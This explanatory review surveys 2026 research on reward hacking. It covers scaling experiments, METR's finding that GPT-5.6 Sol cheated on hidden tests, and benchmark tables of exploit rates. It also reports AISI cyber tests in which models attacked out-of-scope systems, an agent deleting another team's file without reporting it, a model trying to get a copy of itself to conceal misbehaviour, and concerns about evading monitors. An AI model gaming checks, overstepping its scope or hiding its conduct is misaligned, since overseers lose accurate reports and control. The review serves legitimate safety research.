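In Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, policy size hardly affected overoptimization. Some newer studies of language model judges and simple environments suggest the same.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a verifier model checked the answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular symptom. A panel of three stronger models checked the same criteria but played no part in training.

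The researchers measured exploitation using the criteria that the verifier marked as satisfied at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the verifier newly marks 100 equally important criteria as satisfied and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

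With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier on medical questions, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The choice of verifier mattered far more than the policy's size. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as verifier, the 7-billion-parameter policy's rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

This is one of the few comparisons that change the size of the policy while keeping the training set-up the same. But the measure is a share of newly credited criteria, so it doesn't show whether larger policies collected more false credits in total. Many of the failures also look like incomplete answers that a lenient verifier accepted, which even a small model can write. In about a third of the failures across all the main runs, a criterion required several things and the verifier gave credit for only one. In another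 fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned the criteria. They generated answers with the criteria in the prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the criteria there. The gap narrowed during training, which suggests that the policy increasingly answered as if it had seen the criteria. With the weak verifier, however, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the verifier's reward kept rising. The later gains in reward therefore don't seem to have come from learning the criteria better. They might have come from learning what the verifier would wrongly accept, which this measure doesn't capture.

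The effect of model size can also depend on the training algorithm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several algorithms using an easily exploited reward. Under GRPO, the hack rate stayed between 48% and 53% across model sizes, but the algorithm that led to the least hacking changed with size.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied simpler exploits. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid environments, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in them. They trained the models on a reward the models could observe and tracked a hidden reward that represented the designer's intention. Before training, all four models scored poorly on both rewards, and the gap between the two scores opened only later.

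In the Boat Race environment, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The models instead learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Both the 7 and 14 billion parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

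Another environment, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut that reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Observed reward rose from about 25 at 7 billion parameters to 40 at 14 billion, and hidden reward rose from about 10 to 25. The larger model therefore behaved better overall, but the gap between observed and hidden reward stayed at about 15 points. The 7-billion-parameter figures describe two of three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter runs ended before training had fully converged.

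Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure of exploration. The models found a rewarding shortcut almost immediately, and training reinforced it before they had tried the intended behavior. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. The sampling explanation also applies to the honest solution here, because training can't reinforce a full lap that the policy never completes.

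Extra ability can sometimes help a policy find that solution. In an environment where the agent had to cross an island without stepping into water, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode quickly brought a smaller penalty than wandering. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but this didn't happen reliably.

Ability therefore seems to matter most when an exploit takes skill and the model can't solve the task honestly. It matters less when every model can find the exploit by chance. Extra ability can even reduce hacking if it lets the model do the task as intended.

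### Comparing different models

Hack rates from different models are weak evidence about the effect of size. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and declined to infer a general effect of size from these rates, because the models also differ in training, architecture, prompts and tasks. They recommend that studies report whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit and whether the behavior continued after the loophole was closed. They also warn against assigning a failure to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories by its symptoms alone, because each category requires evidence of a specific mechanism.

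Two models of the same size can have very different exploit rates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates of 12% to 16% for R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, and below 1% for V3.

A model's earlier training can also affect an experiment's results. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B because both predate the routine use of verifiable rewards in post-training. A newer model might already have learned to exploit tests, or to avoid doing so, which would make it hard to tell how much of its behavior came from the experiment.

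Differences between model families can look like effects of size. On HumanEval, the largest of the three models Khalifa and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B, ended with a hack rate of 0.17, less than half that of either 7-billion-parameter model. This doesn't fit the size part of their conclusion, that larger and coding-specialized models were more vulnerable to reward hacking. It also doesn't show that larger models hack less, because Qwen3-8B comes from a different family than the other two and was trained differently.

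For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. In separate fine-tuning experiments, gpt-oss models carried it over much more readily.

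Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models did learn to hack, but within each environment, every problem had the same loophole. A model that generalizes poorly between exploits could still learn a single exploit that works on every problem. If so, the result of a comparison between model families might depend on how many kinds of exploit the environment contains.

Telling models about the exploits in advance can also hide an effect of size. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced Anthropic's coding experiments with open models and found consistent hacking across a range of them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives their sizes as 7 and 32 billion parameters for Olmo-3 and 20 and 120 billion for gpt-oss. But these models, like those in Anthropic's experiments, didn't have to discover the exploits, and greater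 ability might have helped most with discovering them.

A fairer test would fine-tune several sizes of one model family to hack equally often at the start, then train them all the same way. If the larger models still began hacking sooner, chance discovery alone couldn't explain the difference. Repeating the runs with and without a description of the tests would help show how much of the difference depends on what each model knows about its evaluator.

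## How often do current models exploit their evaluators?

Training experiments can show how an exploit spreads through a policy, but the researchers usually choose the loophole and train fairly small models. To measure how often released models exploit their evaluators, researchers give the models tasks and count the exploits.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked some of METR's evaluations. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, these included tasks scored by time or another measurement. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, adds that METR caught models finding leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copying the grader's answers.

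### Cheating that spoiled a measurement

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

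METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR did not give a percentage, but the cheating had a large effect on its main measurement, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

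| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, because METR had flagged every attempt the model made at them. The usual rule may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

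In both examples, the model had to look for information about its evaluator, so they can't be explained as honest mistakes that a limited test missed. This search is evidence that the model represented the weakness as well as exploiting it. METR did the work under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the text, but says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Shortcuts next to honest solutions

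"Reward Hacking Benchmark", from May 2026, reports how often 13 models exploited their evaluators on tasks they could also solve honestly. The tasks involve building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records scattered across files. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks, with 15 minutes per task. The instructions didn't mention cheating or oversight.

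The benchmark records every command and file access, then applies fixed rules to flag six kinds of exploit. These include reading leaked answers, changing the code that measures the result, skipping required steps and writing output that only satisfies a shallow check. A run can be flagged as exploitative even if its answer is correct. For example, one task required o3 to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight.

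The table lists eight of the 13 models, ordered by how often they completed the standard tasks. The harder versions contain the same shortcuts but take more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
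| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two most successful models were almost equally good at the tasks, but one never triggered the rules on the standard versions, while the other triggered them in 11.8% of cases. Small differences in the table mean little, because a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1-Zero runs from 10.0% to 18.5%.

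DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, so the gap between 0.6% and 13.9% must come from their post-training. V3 relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of omitting the rest of V3's post-training.

The paper finds that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploitation rates. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check how the paper grouped the models. In the Anthropic pair, the paper treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a rate of 3.9%, as the more reasoning-focused model, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 came later.

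Exploit rates rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. The paper's explanation is that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work gets harder. Part of the rise may simply come from the harder tasks taking more steps. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so models had nearly twice as many chances to trip a rule. If the chance per call stayed the same, o1's rate would rise from 6.8% to 12.6%, close to the measured 12.4%. GPT-4o's rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.7%, well short of the measured 4.1%. Difficulty may therefore have had a separate effect on models that seldom cheat when the work is easy, though the counts behind those small rates are low.

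A hardened version of the benchmark's environment protected the files used for grading, checked each step and limited what the model could read. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 standard rates average only 4.6%, so this comparison presumably includes some of the longer or harder tasks.) Models evidently could do most of this work without the shortcuts. However, some of the drop in exploits is a result of the method, because a model can't be flagged for reading leaked answers once the file is gone.

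### Breaking the rules in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs tests with more explicit limits. A model attacks a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, and each task defines which targets and methods are allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid.

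Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

These attempts didn't necessarily succeed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results. It counted the attempts using a language model that read each run's actions and reasoning. AISI repeatedly adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and regards the counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts.

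AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats. It concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect the cheating rate. Five models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a strong one should have been visible.

Models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about them. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood what the task allowed. This matters for classification because a model that misreads a task's scope isn't exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Misunderstanding is less likely in other cases. In some runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert.

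### Rates from under 1% to over 60%

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, has the widest range of results. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary agentic tasks and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

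Four of the figures in the table come from the tracker. Another four, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
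| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest. Rates also varied widely among Google's three models in the table, from 8.0% to 62.8%.

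Gray Swan's definition covers more than exploiting an evaluator. Faisal says that tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary all count. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This met the literal request, but it looks as much like carelessness as like exploiting a flaw in a check. Without a breakdown by type, we can't tell how much of a rate such as 50.9% comes from models fooling a scorer.

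### When the answer isn't there

Gui tested whether models look for leaked answers when there are none to find. A benchmark with real leaks can't easily separate the habit of looking from the reward for finding one. He used 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. He blocked network access, gave the models read-only access, and removed later versions of the code from each project's history, so the official fix wasn't available. Nine models attempted each task three times, for 60 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline, and the other eight models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Gui didn't test GPT models because they weren't compatible with his software.

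Gui defines cheating as trying to obtain information that comes from after the task's starting point or that contains the answer. Ordinary browsing of a project's history doesn't count, nor does remembering a fix from training. Nearly every model tried to find the answer at some point. Typically, a model began honestly, got stuck, looked for the fix in the project's history, and then searched more widely on the machine.

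Gui lists the kinds of attempt seen on each task, without ranking the models or giving a rate per run, but the models still differ greatly. One of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks concerns a build failure, where some of the searching is legitimate. On the other nine, both MiniMax models made attempts on eight and Kimi K3 on three, while Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 made none. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged action across all 20 tasks was on the build task, and Gui considers it ordinary engineering.

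The attempts clustered on tasks where a model's results varied most between runs, which Gui takes as a sign of difficulty. He argues that the behavior is "a *learned shortcut*" acquired in training environments that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence. Companies often build such environments by copying a whole software project and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix in the files. Training would then have rewarded models for searching for the fix, which would explain why they still search when there is no fix to find.

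Gui had no access to the models' training, though, so this remains an inference. Models could also have learned about leaky benchmarks from ordinary text. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier commit and that the fix might still be in the files. It used this knowledge of how people build evaluations to choose its next step. A learned habit and reasoning about the evaluator are compatible explanations here, since training could have strengthened both.

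### When only cheating passes

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested agents on programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, where one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told the model to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. An agent could stay honest by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

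Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put 408 agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared record of its members' submissions. In the first round the records were empty, so the agents had no examples of cheating to copy, but 133 of them (33%) still cheated.

A further experiment traced the increase mainly to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents on teams without it. The sentence told agents how to pass, but it may also have suggested that passing by any means was acceptable. Vaid favors the second explanation, partly because agents often cited acceptance when they copied a teammate's cheat.

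Seeing another agent's cheat had an even larger effect. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Why an average would be meaningless

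With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time in one set-up and 96% of the time in another, so a hack rate describes a model in a particular set-up. METR also says that the instructions and the wording of a task can influence the rates it observes. The studies also differ in what they count.

| Study | What the rate counts | Opportunity to cheat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Attempts at a task or chain with a flagged exploit, even if the answer is right | Shortcuts exist alongside honest solutions | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
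| AISI | Runs with an attempt, successful or not | Rules put some routes to the answer off limits | All five models attempted to cheat in some runs |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, broadly defined, averaged over scenarios | Shortcuts in ordinary agent tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models |
| Gui | Tasks with an attempt in any of three runs | No shortcut can succeed | 0 to 8 of nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks |
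| Vaid | Submissions that pass a faulty test by breaking the rules | Only cheating passes | 33% for one model in the first round on a team |

An average of these figures would depend mostly on which tests it included. The drop from o3's 11.8% in one study to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in another doesn't measure progress at OpenAI, because the two studies used different tasks and definitions.

None of the rates applies to everyday use either, because researchers pick tasks that contain shortcuts or are hard enough to make cheating more likely, and most real requests may have neither feature. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and a language model classified 217 of its 3,607 published reports, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. That is a share of complaints rather than tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks went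 well, how many hacks went unnoticed or how many of the reports are accurate. The collection shows that users believe they encounter reward hacking outside tests, but not how often it happens.

### Ability permits it, training sets the frequency

The rates can't be combined across studies, but within each study, exploitation is widespread and the most capable models aren't the worst. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate in "Reward Hacking Benchmark" and no flagged exploits on the standard tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and exploitation. Gray Swan found the lowest exploitation rate in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, and the highest in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

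Ability alone doesn't explain how often models exploit their evaluators, since o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks but had different exploitation rates. Inability also can't explain why Opus 4.5 didn't read a file of answers next to its inputs. The more plausible explanation is that capability determines which exploits a model can carry out, while its training determines how often it tries them. If so, a low rate can come from either little ability or good training. GPT-4o's 0.9% may partly reflect exploits it didn't think of or couldn't complete.

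Several differences in training could explain a low rate. A company might have removed leaks from its environments, penalized exploits it detected, taught the model to report broken tasks, or used less reinforcement learning. We can't tell from published rates which of these was responsible. The models compared also differ in many other ways, which is why Ulurmak and Kurban declined to infer a general effect of size from such comparisons. The claim that capability isn't sufficient for a high rate is better supported than any claim about which training method keeps the rate low.

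Which developer's models exploit evaluators least also changes with the situation. According to Vaid, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5. In Vaid's own experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never cheated, and every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats. The model versions differ, but the reversal is a reason not to treat low exploitation as a stable trait of one company's models.

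### Do stronger models hide it better?

The low rates at the top could also mean that capable models cheat in ways evaluators miss, or recognize tests and behave well only there. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehavior partly reassuring, because detecting it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. Its reasons include incidents at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

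Detection is imperfect. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of exploits in "Reward Hacking Benchmark" came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on stated reasons would have missed the other 28%. The benchmark's rules use actions instead, and a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. But zero out of 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, which is higher than many of the measured exploit rates. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly cautions that the counts in its review of cheating in agent evaluations show what its current transcript tool detected and are not definitive claims about any model.

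Hidden cheating could explain the whole spread in rates only if some models hid it very well. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often as Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan would have to miss 90% of Astra's cases while catching all of Neon's. If Astra cheated as often as Grok 4.7, Gray Swan would have to miss more than 98% of Astra's cases. Hiding also can't account for Vaid's result with Claude Opus 5.5. The model reported the faulty test each time instead of passing it, so it had no success to hide.

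Recognizing the evaluation is harder to rule out. A programming problem with one contradictory test is unusual in real work, and Claude Opus 5.5 may have learned what evaluators want in that situation. But recognizing an evaluation doesn't reliably lead to good behavior. Some of Gui's models noted that they were in a benchmark and kept looking for the answer, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used that realization to decide where to search. Awareness of an evaluation could therefore raise or lower the measured rate of exploitation.

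A new model can also do well on one test and badly on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions in simulated cybersecurity evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. Less than three months later, Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may prompt misbehavior in different ways. Either way, the low rate doesn't guarantee restraint in cybersecurity work.

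Better tests can settle part of this question. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains planted exploits whose use a program can detect, so the count doesn't depend on a human or a model noticing them. The benchmark also varies how much detail the prompt gives about the exploit, to test whether a warning prevents hacks it doesn't describe. A model can't easily hide its use of a planted exploit, but it could still find an unplanned one or recognize the set-up. METR doubts that testing before release can ever show whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, and says that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
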